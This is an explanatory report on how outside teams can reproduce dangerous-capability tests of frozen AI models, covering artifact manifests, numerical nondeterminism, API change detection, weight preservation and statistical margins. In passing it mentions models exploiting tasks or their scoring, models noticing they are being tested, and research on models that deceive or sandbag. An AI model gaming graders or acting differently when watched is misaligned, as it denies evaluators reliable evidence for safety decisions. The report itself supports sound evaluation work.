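# Independent reproduction of dangerous-capability tests on frozen AI models, with hazardous outputs restricted

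## What is a dangerous-capability test, and why should outsiders rerun it?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could materially help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack, or could do harm by acting on its own. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, some governments run their own, and the results inform decisions about which models to sell and with what protections. A result is more credible if a separate team can repeat it. That is harder here than in most of science, because the company owns the model and has good reasons not to hand it over, and because hardly anyone should read some of the model's answers.

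CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 piece from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on some credible path to harm. Two biology results in the piece show how far an impressive skill can fall short of that standard. Non-experts who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. A test score usually covers only one step on the path to harm, so a claim that a model is dangerous also needs an argument about the other steps.

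Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house, according to the model's *System Card* (2026) (a system card is the report that a company publishes alongside a release). The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Independent evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can finish by itself; Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive or deliberately underperform; SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities; and Irregular, a security company that tests hacking skills. The field is young. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices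 for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

### From a set of tasks to a published score

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone with an ordinary science degree solve laboratory problems they normally couldn't. In this invented example, which follows standard steps, the team writes down exactly what it will measure. It then hires biologists to write, say, 100 problems and a rubric that states what an answer must contain to earn each score. The team keeps the problems private because if they leaked into a later model's training data, that model could score well from memory, which evaluators call contamination.

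Next the team has to choose which version of a model to test, because one product name can cover several. Training produces a series of saved states, or checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), and a company may test several before choosing one to release. The released model also has safeguards: training that makes it refuse harmful requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring. Developers may also keep a helpful-only model, a version without the refusal training, which will attempt almost any task a tester gives it.

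A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that gives the model each task, supplies tools, sets a budget and records what happens, and it can change the result a good deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in the company's own cyber tests, GPT-5.5 did better on long tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the important parts stayed available. Without that feature, the tests would have understated the model's ability.

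Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, more tools, repeated attempts or further training. The risk is that a team tunes its prompts on the same questions it uses for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, addresses this in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It suggests using two to five tasks to get to know the model's behaviour and roughly 70–80% for tuning, and holding back the remaining 20–30% until the final run. With 100 problems, the published score may be based on about 25.

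Each attempt at a task in the final run is a trial, and each trial leaves a transcript, the full record of prompts, outputs and tool use. A program, another AI model or a human expert then grades it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two ways to summarize many trials in one number. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of succeeding every time, written pass^k, is *p*^*k*. If *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, pass@k is about 65% and pass^k is one in ten billion. A shop with a customer-service bot cares about pass^k. An attacker may need only one success, so pass@k is often the more accurate measure of a dangerous capability. Readers can't learn much from a reported "10%" unless they also know the number of attempts.

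Last, the developer compares the evidence with a threshold. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new kinds. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and chose its protections accordingly. It also conceded that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold.

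### Errors in both directions

When a capability threshold determines which protections a model gets, a measurement error can lead a company to release the model with the wrong ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale, and it significantly strengthened the model's protections. If the tests had missed that ability, OpenAI would presumably have released the model with weaker protections.

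A test can easily give false reassurance of this kind by accident, because many of the things that can go wrong lower the score, such as a missing tool, an unexpected refusal, or a task that nobody could solve as written. Anthropic's engineers consider a 0% pass rate over many trials more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable model. False alarms, which come from leaked answers and shortcuts that fool the grader, also do harm. A company may restrict a model that would have helped biologists or the people who defend computer networks, and after a few false alarms, fewer people will believe the next warning.

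Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that giving outside evaluators more access and more time would reduce both kinds of error. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that system cards can give little detail about how a company reached its results.

### Reproduction, replication and reanalysis

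Outsiders can check a result in several ways, but scientific fields use the words "reproducibility" and "replicability" in contradictory ways. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and "replicability" as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each use their own data.

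In AI, a reproduction is a second team's rerun of the same test on the same frozen artifacts, which are stored, unchanged copies of the checkpoint, tasks, harness, settings and grading rules. A replication studies the same question with new tasks or methods. A reanalysis rescores existing transcripts, so it does not require running the tested model again. Industry usage differs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, uses "replication testing" for what the National Academies would call reproduction. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that METR's external testing was consistent with the company's own assessment, but "consistent" alone could describe the result of any of these checks.

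The distinction matters because each check misses some mistakes. An exact rerun is a poor way to find a bug in the test code, since the second team runs the same code. It can expose faults peculiar to the first team's set-up, such as a badly configured server, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that implementation errors may emerge when outsiders follow the documented procedure. Reading transcripts often works better. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares AI agents, reports that log analysis revealed benchmark examples in one agent's prompt after testing of that agent had finished. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many such cases, including a scoring bug in a METR task suite that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% weaker than it was. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint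 UK AISI and CAISI paper, recommends reading a sample of transcripts, such as those of runs that hit tool errors or successes that took suspiciously few steps.

Weak elicitation calls for a replication, because if the first team gave the model too small a budget, a faithful rerun will return the same low score and seem to confirm it. In a UK AISI test on simulated networks, which OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. Transcripts can at least give reason to suspect weak elicitation, because they show where the grader counted a failure when the model had refused a task or lacked a tool.

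Rescoring the same transcripts can reveal lenient grading. One measure of a model's capability is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a stated reliability. METR's tests of GPT-5.4 initially gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate for the same model fell to about 6 hours.

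An exact rerun is the natural check for selective reporting. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores on single runs will vary around 40% with a standard deviation of about 5 points. A developer that ran the test five times and published only the lowest score would, on average, report about 34%. A fresh run would probably score nearer 40%. One such result could not prove selective reporting, but several would start to suggest it. Charnock and colleagues point out that lasting access to the same model keeps developers from picking out their high-scoring runs. In dangerous-capability tests, developers would instead be tempted to pick the low-scoring ones.

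Reruns take time and computing power, and the Frontier Model Forum says that assessors more commonly focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Reanalysis takes far less of both, but it is the check that depends most on outsiders reading what the model wrote.

### Three secrets

To rerun a dangerous-capability test, a second team needs the same model, often with the safeguards off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused. The company could conclude that the ability was missing only because a "helpful-only" version, which lacks those safeguards, tried the task and stayed well below the level required. But a helpful-only model is also a target for theft and abuse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious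 evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack.

The outputs of these tests can be hard to share. When a test comes out positive, the transcripts that prove it may contain working answers. Publishing only the score reveals nothing hazardous, but it will mainly persuade people who already trust whoever did the scoring. The full record might persuade a sceptic, but it might equally instruct an attacker. Negative results are easier to share, although failed attempts can still contain useful fragments. The most important safety claims are therefore likely to be the least reproducible. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, includes a tier for claims whose evidence even a confidential panel could not review.

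"Confidential" covers three different secrets here, and they have different owners.

- **The developer's weights** are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model for good, and can try to strip out its safeguards at leisure.
- **The evaluator's test questions** need protecting from the developer as much as from anyone, since a company that trains on them, even by accident, spoils the test. A well-chosen set may also hint at where the hard steps lie.
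- **The hazardous outputs** are answers that would themselves help someone cause serious harm if they spread. Most employees of the developer and of the evaluator have no more need to see them than the public does.

An arrangement that protects one secret can easily expose another. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the weights stay with the developer, but the questions and answers both pass through the developer's machines. If the developer sends the weights to the evaluator, the questions stay private, but the developer no longer has sole control of the weights. Publishing the transcripts would settle many arguments about grading, but it would also reveal the questions and the hazardous outputs. Contracts protect some of these secrets better than others. A company can sue over leaked weights and an evaluator over leaked questions, but leaked hazardous text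 harms people who were not party to any contract.

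## What has to be frozen for two teams to test the same thing?

When two teams test what they believe is the same model and get different scores, they need to know whether anything else differed, including the weights. A frozen test includes the weights, the software and settings that run the model, the tasks and the machines they take place on, and the grading rules and human results needed to interpret the score.

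### What each artifact does to a score

A company may test one checkpoint in March, train it for another three weeks, and sell the result under the name in the test report. Further training can add or remove a capability, so the second team needs the saved weights that the first team tested.

The same model can be run at different levels of numerical precision. To save memory, a provider may round the numbers that make up its weights from 16 bits to 8, a process called quantization. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several open models with their 8-bit versions. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, while the larger Llama 3 70B stayed at about 35.6%. On a set of hard science questions, the 70B model rose from 29.6% to 33.2%. Because the effect varies by model and test, a team that has only the 8-bit version can't apply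 a standard correction to its score.

Both teams must use the same sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often. The teams must also use the same number of attempts per task and the same system prompt, which is the set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A system prompt that asks for short answers could cut off the reasoning that a hard problem needs.

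The harness, tools and budget can matter more than any of this, as the GPT-5.5 and UK AISI cyber tests showed. Teams should record time limits separately from token limits, because a model on slower hardware processes fewer tokens in an hour.

Charnock and colleagues warn that the guardrails on a commercial model can hide the limit of what it can do, so the manifest (the list of everything frozen) should record which filters were on and which version of the model produced the answers.

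Small changes to the tasks can matter too. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends asking a question in several phrasings, to check that the result doesn't depend on one of them. A second team needs the exact wording, including any worked examples in the prompt. For tests where the model operates a computer, the team also needs the environment image, a stored copy of the machines, files and software that the model works on. Otherwise, a routine software update could fix the weakness that a cyber task asks the model to find, and every model tested afterwards would fail.

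Stricter grading can halve a result, as it did for METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon. Human baselines are the hardest to freeze. If a team recruits a new internet-only group for a biology test two years later, the internet will have changed, and ordinary search results may include answers written by AI. The team can keep the original participants' scores, instructions and time limits, but it can't test the same people again under the original conditions.

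### A manifest for an invented cyber test

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character string for a file of any size, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can find a hidden file on a small simulated company network. The test and hashes below are fictional, and the table shows only each hash's first eight characters.

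| Frozen file | What it records | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint 41,000, helpful-only version, 16-bit | 7c1e09ab… |
| Serving configuration | Software version, GPU type and number, batch size | e05b72d4… |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, ten attempts per task, random seeds | 19fa6c30… |
| System prompt | Full text | b8d3415e… |
| Harness | Code, tool list, rule for condensing earlier work | 42e7f98c… |
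| Budget | 50 million tokens or eight hours per attempt | d16a0b57… |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters off | 5f90ce21… |
| Tasks | 30 private tasks for the final run | a37b84f6… |
| Environment image | Simulated network and its software | 0ce52d9b… |
| Grading rules | Program that checks for the hidden file | 96b1fa73… |
| Human baseline | Times and results of 12 professionals | f42d680e… |
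| Transcripts | 300 final attempts | 38ac17e5… |

The developer should publish every hash except that of the transcripts before the final run, and add the transcript hash afterwards. Otherwise it could change the grading rules after seeing the results and then hash the changed version.

A second team that receives all the files can recompute the hashes to confirm that it has the listed versions. It can count the transcripts, since 30 tasks with ten attempts each should produce 300, and run the grading program on them to see whether it returns the published score. If the tasks have to stay private, the developer can show them to a trusted reviewer a year later, and the reviewer can use the hash to check that they are the ones the developer listed before the run.

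Hashing a short settings file may not keep it secret. There may be only a few thousand plausible combinations of temperature, attempts and budget, so an outsider could hash each one until they found a match. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

Matching hashes don't prove that the developer used these files. The safeguards file contains the words "filters off", and its hash will match whether or not anyone turned the filters off. The hashes also can't rule out selective reporting or contamination. If the harness sends answers to another company's model for grading, that model may change while every file on the list stays the same.

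Weight hashes can also be misleading. Saving the same weights in a different file format changes the hash without changing the model. Two teams with identical weight files can still run them at different precision, because serving software often converts the weights as it loads them. The serving configuration therefore needs to be recorded separately.

### Why the same weights can write different text

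Two copies of a model often write different text even with matching files and the temperature at zero. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

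The same request may get one answer when a server is busy and another when it is quiet. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this mainly to the way servers handle requests in batches. The software splits up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which a processor's many cores finish their work.

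To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model for a short account of the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. The new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the new software.

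Tiny rounding differences have this effect only when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. If rounding reverses the order of their scores, the software picks the other token, and the model continues from different text. Such a flip is more likely in longer outputs. If the chance of a flip were one in 10,000 at each token, independently, about 10% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. Models that reason at length or work through a long cyber task often write far more than 10,000 tokens.

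The flips can change scores as well as wording. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model in a common 16-bit format, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points on a maths competition and about 1 point on a larger set of maths problems. The competition has only 30 questions, so each flipped answer moves the score by more than 3 points. Many dangerous-capability tests are about as small. When the researchers ran the same model in 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on the competition disappeared.

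Two 16-bit formats can also produce different answers. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 and FP16, which divide their 16 bits differently, on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of answers diverged, depending on the model and the test. On one set of school maths problems, 19% of a small model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On programming tasks, the same model wrote identical text in both formats only 26% of the time, but its pass-or-fail results matched 98% of the time, so a second team that gets different text may still get much the same score.

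Later work has made exact repetition more practical, though not automatic. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, now offer deterministic modes. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in *Vosti* by comparing every bit of the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Three of the four configurations matched perfectly on a Llama model. On a Gemma model, all four sometimes failed, and vLLM's mode matched in none of the 90 comparisons in which the server processed the same prompt in pieces of different sizes. The researchers' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than both programs' ordinary modes.

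These modes are slower, which has discouraged commercial providers from adopting them. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which only one request out of 11 needed a deterministic answer, yet the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%. It proposes checking only the requests that need determinism, which saves time when there are few of them. In a model evaluation every request needs it, and *CoRun* (2026) reports higher throughput in that case by padding each batch to a fixed shape instead.

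How much rounding effects matter depends on the second team's goal. To confirm that a particular transcript came from a particular checkpoint, the team needs an exact replay, so the manifest has to fix the hardware and serving software closely. For a score averaged over many attempts at a normal temperature, the deliberate randomness of sampling will usually be larger than the rounding effects. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated runs with error bars where a team has the resources, and 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero. Long agent tests will vary even on a deterministic server, because the server can't make a simulated network respond at exactly the same moment in each run.

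### Noticing a changed model from outside

Many outside testers never receive a model file to hash. Instead, they use an API to send prompts to the company's servers and get answers back. The company could change the model between the two tests, perhaps without realising it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, recall that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That year, rogue employees or bad updates also altered the system prompt for Grok users on X three times.

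Comparing answers to the same prompts at temperature zero raises constant false alarms. Cai and colleagues compared answers from several commercial services with answers from their own copies of two open models, and across 100 prompts the texts never matched exactly. Subtler text comparisons missed real differences. The classifiers they trained to tell full-precision models from their 8-bit versions by their writing did no better than chance. Another test, which compared the overall distribution of answers, could detect an 8-bit version of a large model. But when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute, it flagged a difference about as often as it would by chance.

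A model's token probabilities carry more information than its text. Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability, or logprob, for each of the few most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and repeat this several times. Because logprobs vary between requests, they average them for each token and measure the gap between the earlier averages and the later ones. They then shuffle the earlier and later responses together many times and count how often a random split produces a gap at least as large. If random splits rarely do, the model or its serving set-up has probably changed.

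In their experiments, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods they tested. They also monitored 189 commercial connections for more than four months. They found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per connection per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. But only 23% of the connections they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned logprobs.

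Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get round this by using near-ties, the same thing that makes exact replay difficult. They look for prompts on which the model sometimes outputs one token and sometimes another, even at the lowest temperature, and record how often each appears. A slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. The method needs only ordinary text output, costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods, and worked on most of the 131 connections they tried.

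All these methods detect a change without identifying its cause. New GPUs and new weights can have similar effects on the results, and the statistics don't show whether the model has become more dangerous. The methods also compare later answers with whatever the tester first saw, so an outside team should record a set of reference answers on its first day with the model. If possible, it should also get the developer to record answers to the same prompts from the checkpoint in the manifest. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that can detect even 4-bit substitutes, but it is designed for services running open-weight models, where the auditor can run a reference copy. An outside auditor can't do that with a secret model, because only the developer has a copy.

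A developer that wanted to deceive could also recognise the audit prompts, send them to the original model, and give everyone else the substitute. Publishing a hash of the weights would not stop this, because API users can't access the file to hash it. The published hash becomes useful if someone with access to the server checks it, if the developer later releases the weights, or if secure hardware can prove which file is running. Even then, a changed hash doesn't show how much the weights changed, because one step of extra training and a completely different model both produce an unrelated string.

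### When a model retires

Once a company stops serving a model, outsiders who depended on its API can't rerun their tests. They can still rescore old transcripts if they kept them, but they can't test whether better prompts or a larger budget would have changed the result. If the company also deletes the weights, nobody can run the model again.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. From that date, the promise also covers models "deployed for significant internal use". Anthropic's reasons include the research value of past models, some users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

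Keeping a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model in service. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which cost about $40 a month to store at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Serving the model requires a set of expensive GPUs, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. The company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, still offers it to paying users and, on request, through the API. It has not committed to doing the same for other models.

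The commitment does not guarantee outsiders access to the stored weights, and it does not cover the serving software, harness or environment images needed to repeat a test faithfully. The weights would be of little use in 2035 if nobody could load them on the hardware available then.

The commitment also does not mention intermediate checkpoints or helpful-only models. Anthropic might count a helpful-only model as being in "significant internal use" if enough of its staff relied on it, but the commitment does not define that phrase. It would probably not cover a checkpoint that the company tested once and then trained further. Yet the most important results can come from these models. In the Claude Opus 5 influence-campaign test, for example, keeping only the released model would preserve the refusal but lose the evidence about ability.

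Other developers seem to have promised less. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs. That was one observer's impression in late 2025, and he may have missed some promises or others may have come later. Open-weight models depend less on promises, because anyone who downloaded a copy can keep it and its hash. Some developers may also be legally required to keep records of their tests, but those records are no substitute for a model that someone can run.

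### Should anyone keep the dangerous ones?

The case for deletion is strongest for helpful-only models, because a thief would not have to remove any refusal training. The longer a model is stored, the more time someone has to steal it. Storage is cheap, but guarding a dangerous model well is expensive because the developer has to control who can copy the file, protect the decryption keys, and keep doing both after the staff who ran the original test have left.

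Still, old checkpoints have considerable scientific value. If two teams disagree about whether a model crossed a threshold, rerunning the test on the same checkpoint is often the quickest way to find out which team made the mistake. Old models are also useful for judging new ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which a developer argues that a new model is acceptable because it scores no higher than one already judged safe. If the harness has improved since the old model was tested, a fair comparison requires rerunning that model with the new harness.

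Theft of an old checkpoint also becomes less harmful with time, at least for some models, because a criminal gains little by stealing it once freely available models can do everything it can. The risk is therefore highest in the first months after testing, when companies and governments also rely most on the result and are most likely to dispute it.

Developers don't need to keep every checkpoint, since most never support a public claim. They could reasonably keep the exact version behind any result that influenced a release decision, especially a result close to a threshold, and review it after a fixed period. Between reruns, they could store it encrypted on machines with no network connection and split the key so that no single employee could open it. That would delay a legitimate rerun by a few days, which seems acceptable.

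A developer might instead delete its helpful-only model and plan to train another from the released weights on request. But the new model would have different weights and perhaps different abilities, so testing it would be a replication. If the scores differed, nobody could tell whether the first team had made a mistake or retraining had changed the model.

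## How closely should a second team's result match the first?

Two teams can run the same test on the same weights and get different scores, because a model's words are chosen partly at random and servers introduce small differences. The second team therefore needs a rule for how large a gap between the scores counts as a failure to reproduce the first result. The right rule depends mostly on how many attempts each team made and what decision the score will inform.

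### Three in ten, then six in ten

UK AISI tests hacking ability on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks). A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

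The two checkpoints had different weights, so the May test was not a reproduction of the April one. The numbers still make a good worked example, because in a real reproduction of a long cyber test, each team might well make only ten attempts.

Chance could explain the difference between three successes and six. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to check this, takes the total of 9 successes in 20 attempts as given and assumes that the checkpoint made no difference. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 attempts succeeded. In 62,120 of them, the successes split between the two checkpoints at least as unevenly as three and six. Dividing the second number by the first gives a two-sided *p* of about 0.37, so two equally capable checkpoints would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons.

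If the first team records 3 successes in 10 attempts, the second team would have to record 9 in 10 before *p* fell below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the comparison can easily miss a real difference. If one checkpoint's true success rate were 30% and the other's 60%, ten attempts each would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time.

The usual formula for the number of attempts needed on each side is

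*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With rates of 0.3 and 0.6, the answer is about 42 attempts per checkpoint. Fisher's test is more cautious than this formula and would need nearer 50. At the full budget, 42 attempts could use 4.2 billion tokens.

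The 3 and the 6 alone are not enough to show that the newer checkpoint is stronger. UK AISI may still have been right to call it stronger, because it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

Recording how many steps each attempt completed can provide more information from the same ten attempts. If a team counts only complete attacks, an attempt that stalls at step 31 counts the same as one that stalls at step 3. UK AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 for the April checkpoint and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Two teams could compare their results much more precisely if both published the step count for every attempt.

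### Why the margin has to come first

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two results match. If it did, the easiest way to confirm a result would be to run very few attempts. Even if two teams each got exactly 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between their true success rates would run from about −34 to +34 percentage points. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but that doesn't suggest it was the same model as the April checkpoint.

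An equivalence test deals with this by requiring the teams to show that their results agree. They choose a margin, say 15 points, and calculate the 90% interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies within 15 points of zero, the results match. If the whole interval lies beyond that margin, they don't. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, as it would be for the three and the six, whose interval runs from about −5 to +65 points.

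If both teams have the same true success rate, near 30%, each would need about 160 attempts to have an 80% chance of confirming that their rates are within 15 percentage points of each other, and about 360 for a margin of 10 points. Running that many attempts is easy for short questions but probably infeasible for a 20-hour cyber range. A team that can run only ten attempts should say in advance that it can detect only a very large discrepancy.

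The margin has to be set before the rerun, because afterwards everyone knows which margin suits them. If the first team recorded three successes and the second recorded six in the same number of attempts, a developer could correctly say that the difference was not statistically significant, and a critic could correctly say that the success rate had doubled. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) suggested pre-registration, in which teams write down their methods before they start, after its members got different scores on the same test. The pre-registration for a reproduction should state the margin, the number of attempts, and the rules for awkward cases, such as a run that hits its time limit or a model that refuses.

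It makes sense to require a closer match, and pay for more attempts, when the first score is near a threshold for action, so a fixed number of points isn't always the best margin. Suppose a company will add stronger protections if a model solves half of a set of tasks. Results of 10% from the first team and 25% from the second would lead to the same decision, while 46% and 54% would lead to different ones despite being closer together.

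The margin can also be one-sided. When a developer claims that a model can't do something, a much higher second score is alarming, but a much lower one is mostly a sign that the second team had trouble running the test.

### Tasks, effort and models that notice

More attempts reduce the effect of luck within each task, but they can't make up for having too few tasks. The invented cyber test from the manifest has 30 tasks, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, exact reruns would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the second team instead draws 30 new tasks at random from a pool with the same mix, the standard deviation rises to about 7.5 points, because the team may draw more hard tasks than easy ones, or the reverse. Even with 100 attempts per task, it would be about 7.3. A replication therefore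 needs a much wider margin than a reproduction.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's third joint exercise, which tested two anonymous open-weight models, E and F, on Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and Model E did so for 49%. The result of a single attempt at each task would therefore have depended heavily on luck. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell during the first five attempts and then levelled off.

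Long tasks are especially scarce. UK AISI's set for estimating cyber time horizons has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. If a team adds or removes one or two long tasks, its result for them can change considerably.

Elicitation makes it harder to say how closely results should match, because a second team may deliberately try to get better performance than the first, for example by using a better harness. The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way. It advises keeping prompts and settings constant when testing a particular prompt, but says that a team looking for the limit of a model's ability may need to adapt them.

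UK AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, but it says the limit understates what recent models can do. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. A second team that removed the limit would get a far higher score without contradicting the original result. The clearest approach is to run the original set-up first, then the improved one, and publish both scores.

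Some models also notice that they are in a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reasoning about its test environment, and researchers from Singapore and South Korea saw agents behave as though they knew they were in a simulation. An agent might stop trying because the company in the task is obviously fake, or take a risk that it would avoid on a real network. If one team builds a more convincing environment than the other, the same weights could get different scores. Giving both teams the same environment removes that difference, but the model can still recognise the test in both.

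Graders vary too. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI judges in the third exercise disagreed with human annotators, one about 23% of the time and the other about 28%.

### What happened when institutes compared scores

Government institutes have tried several times to run the same tests together, and the results show how easily competent teams can get different numbers. The institutes mostly chose harmless subjects, so we can't infer from these results how closely two teams would agree on a test about biological weapons.

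In the first exercise in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's score was more than 6 points below the American one, although both teams had put the same worked examples in their prompts. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the way the software picked out the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's score almost equalled the American one.

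On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the American team's score was more than 9 points higher than the British team's. The gap was partly intentional, because the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompt, while the other teams gave basic instructions.

| Test | Model | Singapore | UK | US | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
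| GSM8K, accuracy | Llama 3.1 405B | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% | – |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Llama 3.1 405B | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | – |
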